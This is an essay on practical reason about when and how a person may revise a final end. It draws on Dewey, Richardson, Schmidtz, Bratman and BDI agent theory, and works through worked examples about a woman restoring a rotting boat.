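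Dewey's argument still leaves a difference between ends and side effects. Suppose a woman is working on a boat in her shed, and her children become closer to their father while she is out there. She may foresee this and be glad of it, but she doesn't plan her work to bring it about, and she wouldn't work longer hours if it stopped happening. She plans her work around the boat. Dewey allows for this when he says that people use the end they have in mind to decide what to do next. So he can keep the ordinary idea of an end as long as he denies that a result matters more because it is the end.

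### Aims that come from outside

*Aims in Education* sets three conditions for a good aim. It must grow out of what is already going on, as a farmer's plans must suit his soil and climate. It must be flexible enough to change as the work reveals new facts. And it should free the activity, meaning, for Dewey, that it should help the person carry on with something worth doing in its own right. A farmer who is fond of his animals finds value in every part of the day's work, but one who keeps them only for the money puts up with most of it for the income.

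Dewey thought that an aim imposed from outside fails on all three counts. He called it "always rigid" because nothing that happens during the work can confirm or refute it. If the work goes badly, people blame the conditions and never ask whether the aim was reasonable. He had schools in mind, where teachers receive their aims from their superiors and pass them on to the children. Because the aim will apply whatever the teachers observe, they have little reason to observe closely. A reward function that a designer fixes before an AI system starts work is an aim of this kind.

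An aim set by someone else can still change, though. Suppose the boat belongs to a customer who has ordered a boatyard to restore it. When the carpenter finds the rot and telephones her, she decides that a new boat would be cheaper, and his aim changes. Meanwhile, someone who chose her own aim may cling to it out of pride. Dewey blamed people's attachment to fixed ends on habit and a craving for certainty, which can affect the aims they choose as easily as the aims others give them. So where an aim comes from seems to matter less than whether someone with the power to change it finds out how the work is going and is willing to think again.

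### Whether the new desire is a better one

A person who has gone through all of Dewey's steps will often want something different from what she wanted at the start, but Dewey insisted that whether she ought to want it is a further question. In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he says that the fact that something is desired "only raises the question of its desirability". Calling a thing satisfying reports how it strikes someone now, while calling it satisfactory predicts that it will continue to serve once its conditions and consequences are known. According to *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963), he held that everything desirable is desired, but that much of what people desire is not desirable.

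The American philosopher Morton White doubted that Dewey was entitled to this distinction. In a 1949 article, he criticized Dewey's attempt to treat value judgments as empirical, arguing that no empirical definition of a moral judgment could preserve its force as an obligation. Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, explains that White was not accusing Dewey of the familiar mistake of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Suppose "the boat isn't worth it" means that the woman would stop wanting the boat if she fully understood what it involved. This may well be true, but it is a prediction about her psychology. Similarly, one might define a thing as red if it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, but this gives nobody a duty to see it as red.

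Dewey's defenders think White misunderstood him. Ralston (2010), in *Dewey's Theory of Moral (and Political) Deliberation Unfiltered*, reports that James Gouinlock argued in 1978 that White had misread Dewey's theory of deliberation. Sinclair reads Dewey's practical judgments as directives for dealing with whatever has disrupted people's activity, rather than as part of a theory of obligation. These directives can turn out to be wrong. Dewey's own reply to White appeared only after his death, and White answered it in *Desire and Desirability* (1996).

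Sinclair's account fits what Dewey says about the walker and the suit, but it leaves open how anyone could tell that a directive was wrong. Dewey's test is to act on the directive and see whether one values the results. But acting on it can change the person who does the valuing. If the woman carries on with the boat for two years, she may get used to hardly seeing her children and look back on the project with satisfaction. Dewey noticed this problem in theories that measure actions by the pleasure they produce, since a man could do well by such a measure if he deadened his own sympathies.

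Dewey answered by appealing to character. He thought that before endorsing a desire, people should ask whether they could approve of someone who had it. That gives the woman a reason not to trust the contentment she might feel in two years, because she would not now approve of a mother who could feel it. But she has to rely on her present idea of a good mother, which on Dewey's view is also open to revision. White would probably say that Dewey has brought back the "ought" without explaining it. Dewey could reply that scientists, too, test each belief by relying on others that they may later give up. This seems fair, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants to know what makes the whole set of judgments binding.

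A person can also decide that something isn't worth wanting and still want it. If prizing and appraising were separate, the woman could conclude that the boat was a mistake and long for it as much as ever. Eames shows that Dewey's earlier writings separate the two sharply enough to raise this difficulty, and that Dewey admitted this in a 1949 footnote, where he described them as phases in a single development. On that view, an adult's likings already include some thought about what she likes and why, so what the woman learns about the boat can change how it appeals to her, much as a wine drinker who learns to notice a fault may stop enjoying a wine he used to love.

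This part of Dewey's theory could explain how someone reasons her way out of a final end, but his three examples don't show it happening. The walker would still go to the lake if there were a plank, the villagers would still eat pork if they had a grill, and the man in the shop never had a final end at stake. The case of the woman's boat might show it. Suppose a stranger offered to finish the boat for free, without taking up any more of her weekends. If she had stopped wanting it because she saw what that sort of devotion was doing to her family, she might still not want it.

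## Revising an end by making it specific and fitting it to others

The Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that he held all genuinely practical reasoning to be about ends. Finding out which means will work is theoretical reasoning, like any other inquiry into causes. Someone with no interest in owning a boat could find out whether oak frames will hold in salt water. Suppose the woman learns that she can replace the frames herself in seventy-five weekends or pay a yard to do it with most of her savings. Either would work, so her inquiry into means is over, but she still has to choose between her weekends, her savings and the boat. On Kolnai's view, she begins to deliberate only when she faces that choice.

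A follower of Hume can accept all this and add that the strongest desire will settle the matter. To answer him, one must describe a way of reasoning about ends that does more than compare how strongly they are desired.

### Means and constituents

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two relations in Aristotle's phrase "things toward ends". A thing can be a means that brings about an already definite end, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. It can also be a constituent of an end, so that having it counts in itself as achieving the end, wholly or in part. When the woman watches her daughter play a match, watching is part of being a good mother, not a cause of her becoming one later. She can't work out what else being a good mother involves by learning more about causes. Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating this as an intellectual problem that people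 need practical wisdom to solve.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, denies that deliberating about the constituents of an end amounts to deliberating about the end itself. A man can consider whether to run two miles without considering whether to exercise, and whether to wear a maroon tie without considering whether to wear a suit. This is true of exercise and suits because people know what those are before they choose a run or a tie.

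Some ends are too vague for that. Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) describes Aramis, an automated transport system in which French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, key in a destination and ride there without changes or stops. Plenty of commuters would want that, but the description was too vague for any supplier to bid to make a part. The designers had to finish deciding what they wanted. Schmidtz is still right that they could do so without asking whether the system was worth having.

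### Richardson's conditions

Richardson defines specification as a relation between two ends, or between two norms. He first set out its conditions for norms, in a 1990 article on concrete ethical problems. Applied to ends, they are roughly these:

1. The new end is the same type of thing as the old one. A goal can specify another goal, but a prohibition can't.
2. Anything that would achieve the new end would also achieve the old one.
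3. The new end adds content, for example by saying what, when, where, how or by whom.
4. What it adds is relevant to the old end.

People can specify their ends in this way because their ends aren't absolute to begin with. When the woman said she wanted the old boat back on the water, she didn't mean she wanted this no matter how it was done or what she had to give up.

The rot has revealed a conflict between that end and another, being around while her children grow up. Suppose a sound repair to the worst frames would take twenty weekends instead of the seventy-five that a racing hull needs. She could then make the first end more specific by aiming to get the old boat back on the water as a day boat for the bay, working on it with her children on Saturday mornings. A weekend contains four half-days, so the job would take eighty Saturday mornings, or about a year and a half. This meets all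 four conditions. It is still an end, a day boat in the bay is on the water, and the additions specify what sort of boat she will have and when and with whom she will work on it, which all matter to the job. Building a scale model for the mantelpiece would not qualify, because the old boat would stay in the shed. Restoring the boat in a green hat would not qualify either, because the hat is irrelevant. She has removed the conflict without deciding how many weekends a boat is worth.

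Has she changed her end or only interpreted it? She may not have wanted a day boat and Saturday mornings all along. Another woman with the same vague wish might just as sensibly have specified it as a racing boat to finish once the children had left home. If the wish allowed for both, it didn't already contain either one.

The stranger's offer to finish the boat for free can test this case too. If she would gladly accept, the Saturday mornings were only a plan for reaching an end that hadn't changed. If she would refuse because restoring the boat with her children is now what she wants, she has a new end. Richardson's conditions hold in both cases, since they concern only the content of the two ends, not how she cares about them. So people can revise an end by specifying it, but meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee that they have.

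### Fit without an umpire

A vague end allows many specifications, and Richardson has to explain what makes one more reasonable than another. John Stuart Mill thought that people could choose rationally between conflicting considerations only if one ultimate principle served as "umpire", and he proposed utility. According to Richardson's entry *Moral Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry Sidgwick stated the assumption behind this view, that only a third consideration, more general and more firmly warranted than the other two, could rationally settle a conflict between them. If that consideration then conflicts with another, people must appeal to a still more general one, and so on until they arrive at a single principle.

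According to Garver, Richardson answers that a judgment can be firm without being general. The woman may be surer that she shouldn't miss her daughter's cup final than of any principle about hobbies and families. If a principle implied that she should miss it, she could reasonably correct the principle. Richardson borrows John Rawls's picture of people who "work from both ends", sometimes revising a particular judgment to suit a principle and sometimes the reverse.

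In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson argues that a person should specify an end in the way that makes all her ends fit together best, and that trained perception helps her notice which of them are at stake in a situation. Suppose the woman also wants to keep her savings and to make something with her hands. If a yard restores the boat, she keeps her weekends but spends her savings and misses out on the work. If she waits until the children leave home, she keeps her weekends and her savings, but the hull goes on rotting. Working on a day boat on Saturday mornings fits all her ends except her hope of racing, so she has good reason to choose it.

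She could also get a good fit too easily, by adjusting what she wants to match how things are. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. People do it when they decide that grapes they can't reach are probably sour. If the woman decided that "back on the water" meant afloat for one afternoon, her conflict would disappear. She can resist this because she also wanted a boat she could be proud of, and an afternoon afloat doesn't fit with that. But if she loosened every end at once, she could make almost anything fit, so Richardson's method works only if she holds some ends steady while she revises the others.

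Fit can also change too easily. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), another dissertation, warns that a minor change in circumstances can radically alter which set of goals is most coherent. If her daughter's team moves its practice to Saturday mornings, the woman might do better to work on Sunday evenings. If the price of oak falls, she might do better to build a racing hull after all. Someone who respecified her end after each such change would never finish a boat. The dissertation is right that a coherence theory needs some stability over time, and fit at a single moment doesn't provide it.

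### Howard Raiffa's job offer

In 1957 Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, had to decide whether to leave Columbia University for Harvard. In a story that Petersen repeats, the philosopher Ernest Nagel told him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview by Fienberg (2008), Raiffa says he did apply them. He and his wife Estelle scored and weighted ten objectives, agreeing on practically everything. Columbia was better on some objectives, but Harvard clearly won overall. On a friend's advice, they then told their friends and family that they were going, said nothing to the administration, and waited a week to see how they slept. They slept well and decided to move to Harvard.

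Petersen invents scores for a simpler version with three objectives:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain sum | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard leads Columbia by 2 on research and by 2 on comfort but trails by 5 on culture, so Columbia has the higher unweighted total. Because Harvard's lead is the same on research and comfort, only the weight on culture matters if the weights add up to ten. If that weight is *c*, Harvard's weighted lead is 2(10 − *c*) − 5*c*, or 20 − 7*c*, so Harvard wins whenever *c* is below about 2.9.

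Petersen doesn't think the Raiffas would choose that number arbitrarily. People fret over such choices because they believe that one combination would be better for them and don't know which. He infers that the simple values combine to make a further, vaguer one, something like happiness. This inference is too quick. The fretting shows that people think there is a better answer, but concluding from this that there is a further end requires Sidgwick's assumption.

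On Richardson's approach, the Raiffas could instead ask what they want from "culture". If they mainly want to see their friends, and the friends would happily visit, Harvard might deserve 7 for culture instead of 4. It would then score 73 and beat Columbia on both sets of weights. But if what they love is New York's theatres, making the end more specific won't resolve the conflict, and they will have to decide what to give up.

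Sleeping on the decision for a week fits Richardson's picture better than Petersen's. If the totals had settled the decision, a bad night could not have counted against them. The calculation had already corrected the Raiffas' impression that the choice was close, and they were prepared to let their reaction correct the calculation in turn. They also could not have scored everything that mattered. Raiffa went to Harvard only because of its statistics department, and then found that his academic life revolved around the business school.

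### Petersen's blended values

Petersen tells the story to explore how an AI system could learn a complex final end that nobody can write down. He proposes giving the system many simple values and letting it infer the complex end from them by seeking coherence among them. He calls such an agent "miktotelic", from the Greek for a blended goal.

The simple values have to combine into one overall measure, or the agent couldn't choose an action. But if the agent will always trade one value for another at a fixed rate, Petersen thinks they might as well be a single value. So he adds constraints to the weights. Suppose the Raiffas subtract ten points from the total of any university that scores below 5 on any value. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard's 4 for culture lowers its total from 67 to 57, so Columbia wins with 61. Raising a culture score from just below 5 to 5 is now worth much more to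 them than an equal gain elsewhere on the scale.

Petersen applies this to happiness. If designers rewarded a very powerful system only for the sight of smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces, an example he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If they also rewarded it for laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports and a lack of coercion, it might have to look for the one thing that usually underlies them all. He admits that nobody knows which mixture of simple values would produce the right end, and that with a superintelligence designers would probably not get a second attempt.

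This models an agent learning what its end involves, which is less than revising that end. The designers fix the simple values and the constraints at the start, and the agent finds out what they imply together. If the woman were built this way, she could discover that a day boat suits her better than a racing boat, but she could not conclude that one of her basic rewards wasn't worth having.

### Whether coherence is an end

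If Petersen is right that coherence is itself a fixed final goal, then people who revise their ends by seeking coherence do have a fixed standard for deciding between them. Richardson thinks instead that people can re-specify their standard of coherence along with everything else, so that the deliberator, rather than any standard, "retains reflective sovereignty". In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson says it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure". Petersen is dubious of this sovereign deliberator. He argues that if people are biological machines, some algorithm in them must settle such questions, and that an AI system would certainly need one.

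But a person can follow an algorithm without having it as her end, as anyone does who adds up a bill.

Richardson's definition of specification creates a difficulty for his reply. Coherence is a vague idea, and Millgram, whom Petersen quotes on this, expects it to need specifying. Suppose the woman decides that her ends are coherent enough if she can pursue them all without neglecting any, even if they don't support one another. She has made the idea more definite. But by Richardson's definition, a specification has to fall under what it specifies, so whatever meets her new standard still counts as coherence in the old, vague sense. Re-specifying coherence therefore can't show that she is free of it. To show that, Richardson would need an example of someone who gave up coherence altogether and had good reasons to, and it is hard to see what could make those reasons good if they didn't have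 to fit with anything else she thought. Petersen seems right that something here stays fixed, but it does little to help her choose between ends, since both a day boat and no boat at all could be coherent choices.

### Giving up an end altogether

Specifying an end can't by itself justify abandoning it, because whatever achieves the new end must also achieve the old one, and selling the hull doesn't get the boat back on the water. But the woman could specify a different end. If she comes to understand being around for her children as being free every weekend until they leave home, restoring the boat conflicts with that, and she has a reason to stop. Or she could make her end more abstract, which Richardson also allows. Perhaps restoring the boat was her way of making something fine with her hands, and she could build a table with her son instead. She could still have wanted the boat for its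 own sake, because in Wiggins's terms it was a constituent of the broader end, not a means to it.

A follower of Hume can accept both routes, since in each case she judges the boat by other things she cares about. Schmidtz accepts even more of the instrumentalist's view, and tries to show that people can choose their final ends by reasoning only about means.

Schmidtz's example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has none in mind. He calls settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. When she decides to become a surgeon, she achieves that end, and from then on she can pursue surgery for its own sake. Someone might object that surgery must then be her means to having a career. Schmidtz replies that people's reasons for choosing an end can differ from their reasons for pursuing it. He suggests that he might have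 nurtured his own love of writing partly to get a university job, and might still want to write after he retires. If Kate operated only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But she satisfied her wish to settle on a career when she chose surgery, and she still has reason to operate. If Schmidtz is right, Kate is another counterexample to the regress argument.

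He sees a more general wish behind these, the wish to find something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens a person's will to survive, and surviving lets her pursue what she lives for. Each end in this circle supports another, so she need not take any of them as given. He compares the bare survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind.

A circle like this could also support a life spent on something trivial. Schmidtz discusses a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing his capacity to care about anything else. Schmidtz thinks others can still criticise the man's choice, however satisfied he is, if he could have had more to live for. This criticism is sensible, but it concerns what chess does for the man and leaves open whether chess deserves such devotion. Schmidtz accepts this limit and claims to show only that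 final ends can be rational as choices.

Within that limit, Schmidtz can explain why people give up ends. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find it intolerable, and she sees that it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. Bob regards being high on drugs as good in itself. He can still reject it as a goal, because it would leave him less able to pursue other goals or to care about them, and nobody could depend on him. The woman can ask whether the boat has similar effects on her. After two years of weekends in the shed, her children may have stopped relying on her, and Schmidtz thinks that having people depend on us convinces us, perhaps more than anything else, that what we do is worth doing.

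He also gives her a reason not to count every weekend of work as a loss. People who build model ships want the building to be slow and intricate, and there would be no point in making a ship that took only a moment to assemble. A challenge can be too small or too big, so thirty weekends of careful work may have been part of what made the boat worth restoring, and ninety may be too many. The invented numbers don't reflect this, because in them the first weekend in the shed is as large a loss as the ninetieth.

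## When a newly visible cost should reopen a settled end

Richardson and Schmidtz explain how a person can think about her ends, but she also has to know when to do it. The woman had good reasons for taking on the boat, and she would make no progress if she went over them again whenever she blunted a chisel. But if she found rot all through the frames, it would be foolish to carry on without reconsidering them.

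### What the instrumental requirement leaves open

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means that are in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. By "willing" he meant something closer to intending than to wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a BMW but doesn't intend to work in the kind of job that would pay for one, which isn't incoherent. Korsgaard adds that the principle should concern the means a person believes to be necessary, since nobody is irrational for neglecting a means she has never heard of.

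The woman can satisfy John Broome's version of the requirement by replacing the frames, giving up the boat, or ceasing to believe that the boat needs new frames. To see why she needs the option of giving up the end, suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he has to kill his rival to do so. If having an end were enough to make the means compulsory, reason would require him to plan a murder. On Broome's version, he can comply by giving up power.

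Critics object that these ways of complying aren't equally rational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains. If the woman stopped believing in the rot because the news was unwelcome, she would satisfy the requirement by fooling herself. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that she has to buy the oak. As long as the evidence of rot is good, she can still either replace the frames or give up the boat.

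An agent that couldn't give up its end would have no such choice. If the ruler can change neither his end nor his belief, he can become coherent only by intending the murder. Michael Bratman replies that people have a reason to be coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves. On his view, someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no such reason to be coherent there. But Bratman accepts that coherence is still rationally required, so the ruler would be irrational if he didn't intend the murder.

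The requirement also applies less often than one might expect, because it concerns only what a person must intend now. A new doctoral student who believes she will one day have to submit the final paperwork isn't incoherent if she doesn't yet intend to. She can trust herself to form the intention when the time comes. The woman can likewise leave the frames until spring, and the requirement doesn't determine whether she should spend the winter thinking about them.

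An agent choosing between an end and the means it requires has to weigh them, and the drawbacks of a necessary means count against the end itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a reason to improve his college's policy. Changes need unanimous approval, and an old don resists every one, so the only way to improve the policy is to kill the don. The sensible conclusion is that the need to kill him is a strong reason against improving the policy.

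The cost of a means doesn't count in the same way if she could reach her end without it. Suppose a man ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying there would cost more than he would earn, but a merchant ship will take him for free, so the air fare is no reason to turn down the job. If a yard quotes the woman a ruinous price for the frames, she should check whether anyone can do the work for less before reconsidering her end.

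### Comparing the value of finishing with the remaining cost

Once she knows the cheapest way to finish the boat, she should compare the remaining cost with what finishing is worth to her. Suppose she puts a value in pounds on everything, including her weekends. A finished boat is worth £40,000 to her, and she has already spent £10,000 that she can't get back.

| Remaining cost | Overall result if she finishes | Overall result if she stops |
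|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 − 10 − 35 = −5 | −10 |
| 45 | 40 − 10 − 45 = −15 | −10 |

The 10 she has already spent counts in every outcome, so it can't favour either choice. If finishing will cost another 35, she should finish, because she will end up 5 down instead of 10. She can also regret having begun, since the whole job will have cost 45 for a boat worth 40. If finishing will cost another 45, she should stop. Many people find this difficult and carry on because of what they have already spent.

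Only money that she can't recover counts as sunk. If a dealer would pay 8 for the half-restored hull, she gains 8 by selling it today. Finishing it would gain her only 5 after the remaining 35 in costs, so she should sell.

What she has already spent can also be evidence of how much work remains. She first allowed 30 weekends for the boat and now expects it to take 90, so if she estimates that 35 weekends remain, she should suspect that the work will take 50 or more. Someone who never learned from her overruns could keep working forever, deciding every few months that the boat was worth slightly more than the remaining work.

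Some people stay committed to a project because of their past involvement in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as intuitively sensible, even though it can look like an irrational weighting of sunk costs. The woman might want her fifteen weekends to have been the start of something. If so, finishing this boat would give her something that buying another one couldn't, and she should include that value in the 40. But she should be suspicious of this reason if she first thinks of it after the bad news and it happens to be worth just enough to keep her going.

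The calculation assumes that the boat is worth 40 to her. She can use it to decide whether to go on pursuing the boat, but not whether the boat should be worth that much to her, so a follower of Hume can accept all of it. If the rot has made her doubt the 40, she has to think about the end itself before she can do the calculation.

### Paying to find out

Suppose instead that she has found one soft frame and doesn't know how far the rot goes. The remaining cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60, so it averages 40. Going ahead without finding out is therefore worth 40 − 40 = 0, the same as stopping now.

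A surveyor offers to find out her remaining cost for 1. If it is 20, she will go ahead and gain 20. If it is 60, she will stop and gain nothing. With the survey, her expected gain is 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9, and she would benefit from paying anything less than 10 for it.

The survey is valuable because it might change her decision. If the remaining cost were equally likely to be 20 or 30, she would finish the boat either way, and the fee would be wasted even though the two bills differ by 10.

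She could also find out by starting work. Suppose opening up the first few frames costs 4, would be part of the job anyway, and shows her how far the rot goes. If the whole job costs 20, she has wasted nothing. If it costs 60, she stops and loses 4. This plan is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. So hiring a surveyor who charges 1 is better than starting work, but hiring one who charges 3 is worse.

Reconsidering an end takes time and attention, so it is worth doing only if there is a good enough chance that the agent will change her mind and be right to do so.

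### Why constant reconsideration is a fault

If the woman paid for a survey before each of the next twenty weekends, the fees would total 20, the most she could hope to gain from the boat. She could avoid the fees by reconsidering without a survey, but doing so every Saturday morning would leave her only the afternoons to work on the boat.

Bratman made this a central part of his theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his view, an intention is more than a strong desire, because someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. She stops asking whether to do it, works out how, and rules out plans that conflict with it. She can still reconsider if something important changes. People need such intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with their own later plans and with other people. If the woman has booked a crane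 for April and her brother has taken the week off to help, they both need to know that she won't reopen the decision every Saturday.

Bratman didn't think people should decide afresh each time whether to reconsider, since that would use up the time they were trying to save. They mostly rely on habits, and he judged a habit by how well it serves a person over the long run. A good habit can therefore occasionally lead her to a mistake. If she usually ignores small patches of soft wood, and is usually right to, she may one day ignore one that matters and be wrong about the boat without necessarily being unreasonable.

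In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) describes someone committed to being at the airport by six. If the first taxi doesn't stop, he tries another, walks to a better corner or asks a friend for a lift. He doesn't replan his whole evening. But if he hijacks a bus, he has taken his commitment too far.

Singh thinks it is empty to advise this traveller to keep his intention for as long as it is useful. To follow that advice, he would have to work out from moment to moment what was best for him, and his intention would then have no effect. Singh proposes that an agent should decide at the start how much effort an end deserves, ideally in proportion to its value, and not reconsider it until he has spent well over that amount or tried every easy and safe means he knows. He can then drop the end or commit himself to it again with a new limit.

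A limit of 40 might eventually make the woman who has spent 10 and has 35 to go think again, but by then she would have only about 5 left to pay for a boat worth 40, so she should finish. Singh's limit is useful as a prompt to reconsider, but reaching it isn't in itself a reason to stop. It also comes too late when the bad news is early, as it was for the woman, who found the rot when she had done only half the work she had planned. She should think again when her forecast changes a great deal, even if she has spent very little.

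### Costs that she foresaw

A cost can be painful without being new information. On a dark January morning, when her hands are too stiff to hold a hand plane, the woman wants to reconsider working in the shed. But she knew in August that it would be freezing in January, and she resolved to go out there anyway.

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), argues that she usually shouldn't reconsider. He treats a resolution as an intention that a person forms in order to withstand desires she expects to have later, and weakness of will as giving up resolutions too easily. It can therefore be rational for her not to reconsider, even if reconsidering would change her mind. Temptation affects people's judgement as well as their desires, so at eight in the morning she would probably conclude that the boat had been a silly idea, and by lunchtime she would probably have changed her mind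 again.

One account holds that people resist temptation because they have a second intention to stick to the first. *Resolutions and Strength of Will* gives the example of a smoker who has resolved to quit. His second intention is supposed to stop him from taking a cigarette when offered one. The paper doubts that this account survives a closer look at how temptation works. The doubt seems reasonable, because a temptation strong enough to weaken the first intention could presumably weaken the second.

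Holton's view explains why the woman should treat the cold and the rot differently. She allowed for the cold when she made up her mind, so feeling it gives her no new reason to stop. She didn't know about the rot then, and her resolution was never meant to protect her from learning about it.

The distinction isn't always so clear. She may have known that the shed would be cold without knowing how six hours in it would feel, or that she would be short-tempered with her children all evening. If so, she has learned something by feeling the cost. She can wait until she is warm and rested, and if she still thinks the winters are worse than she expected, she has a reason to weigh the decision again.

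Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, in *Grit* (2019), discuss a different threat to long projects. Someone attempting something difficult will meet setbacks, and each setback is some evidence that she will fail. They argue that a person with grit can reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before concluding that she won't succeed. She can do this without ignoring the evidence, because it often allows more than one reasonable estimate of her chances. People who gave up at the first reasonable opportunity would achieve few difficult things.

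Suppose finishing the boat is still worth 40 to her, and trying will cost her another 30 whether or not she succeeds. If her chance of success is *p*, she should continue when 40*p* > 30, or *p* > 0.75. After she splits three planks in a row, her brother puts her chance at 0.7 and would stop, while she puts it at 0.8 and would continue. If the evidence supports both estimates equally well, neither of them is being unreasonable.

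This defence of grit gives her some freedom only in how she reads ambiguous evidence, and a count of rotten frames isn't ambiguous. It also addresses only whether she can finish. A person can be certain of success and still be wrong to continue if the work will cost more than the result is worth.

### Lowering the standard

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people usually set an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as satisfactory, and take the first option that meets it rather than look for the best one. As they search, the level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

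In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house sets a price and sells if an offer reaches it. Otherwise, he sets a new price the next day. The woman might do the same if she decides to sell the hull, asking for 8 at first and dropping to 6 if she hears nothing for a month.

A lower standard can also be the best policy for someone trying to maximize. Suppose each buyer who comes to see the hull offers between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely, and each visit costs her *c* in time and advertising. If she is holding out for a price *r*, another visit will improve on *r* by (10 − *r*)²/20 on average. She should hold out for the price at which this gain equals *c*. That price is 8 if a visit costs 0.2, and 6 if a visit costs 0.8. So the rising cost of search gives her a good reason to accept less, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

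Simon's seller doesn't need this formula or any idea of what offers to expect, because he learns from his failures. This makes the rule practical, but a few quiet weeks might be bad luck, and if he lowers his price after every quiet spell, he may sell the house for too little.

A falling aspiration level can also change an end. Simon's rule predicts that if the woman wanted a racing boat, she will settle for one that merely floats once the racing hull proves too hard to build. Whether she should settle depends on whether the lesser boat is worth what it will take to build.

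### Commitment in software agents

Bratman's work influenced computer scientists who were designing agents that had to act in a changing world without stopping to rethink everything. They had to write down exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), treated this as part of a "rational balance" among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. They defined an intention as a kind of persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition, an agent has a persistent goal that something be true when:

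1. it has chosen that the thing will be true later;
2. it believes that the thing isn't true yet;
3. it won't drop this choice before it believes either that the thing is true or that it never will be.

An agent built to this definition would finish the woman's boat whatever the repairs cost. Like Aristotle's doctor, it would give up only if it found that success was impossible. Singh objects with the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but changes his mind when he realizes he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe could still go, so this definition doesn't allow him to give up.

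Cohen and Levesque also allowed an agent to drop a goal when its reason for adopting it no longer holds. Singh replies that this doesn't help Joe, whose reason does still hold. He still wants to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel, but the training has turned out to demand more than that is worth to him. One could relax the definition to let agents drop goals that demand too much, but Singh points out that one would then have to explain what makes dropping them rational.

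In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave designers three rules to choose from for when an agent drops an intention. Their agents have beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), and a goal is a desire that the agent has chosen, believes it can achieve, and finds consistent with its other goals. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An agent with single-minded commitment also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An agent with open-minded commitment keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or until it no longer has the goal.

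| What the agent comes to believe | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat is finished | stops | stops | stops |
| Nobody can ever finish the boat | continues | stops | stops |
| Finishing will cost more than the boat is worth | continues | continues | stops if it drops the goal |

A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent puts off its intentions for ever, so every agent eventually gives up each of them. A blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded, even if the boat is beyond repair. Rao and Georgeff prove this as a theorem, and add that the agent really will succeed if its beliefs are always true. In practice, a designer who wanted an agent never to give up could end up with one that wrongly believed it had finished.

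Only the open-minded agent can respond to the rot as the woman does. Under the rule, the agent drops an intention when it drops the goal, but the rule doesn't specify what should make it drop the goal. A designer could use the stopping calculation for this, so that the agent drops a goal once the remaining cost exceeds the goal's value. The agent would then need a figure for that value and for every cost that matters.

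Side effects are easy to miss when deciding whether to reopen an end. Rao and Georgeff made sure that an agent who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, doesn't thereby intend the pain. That seems right, since the woman doesn't intend to miss her daughter's matches. But she does count the missed matches against the boat. An agent that believes its work has a side effect has no reason to stop unless that belief bears on its goals.

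Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It may change its ends but won't reconsider a means once committed to it. Taken literally, this describes someone who no longer wants the boat but keeps sawing oak for it. Singh's theory rules this out because it holds that a rational agent shouldn't be more committed to its means than to its ends. He seems right, except when changing the means would cost more than going through with them.

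How often such an agent should reconsider is partly a practical question that programmers could test. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described a simulated world for such tests, in which a robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear as the robot works, so if it plans for too long, its plan may be out of date. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way to decide when to deliberate would depend largely on the environment.

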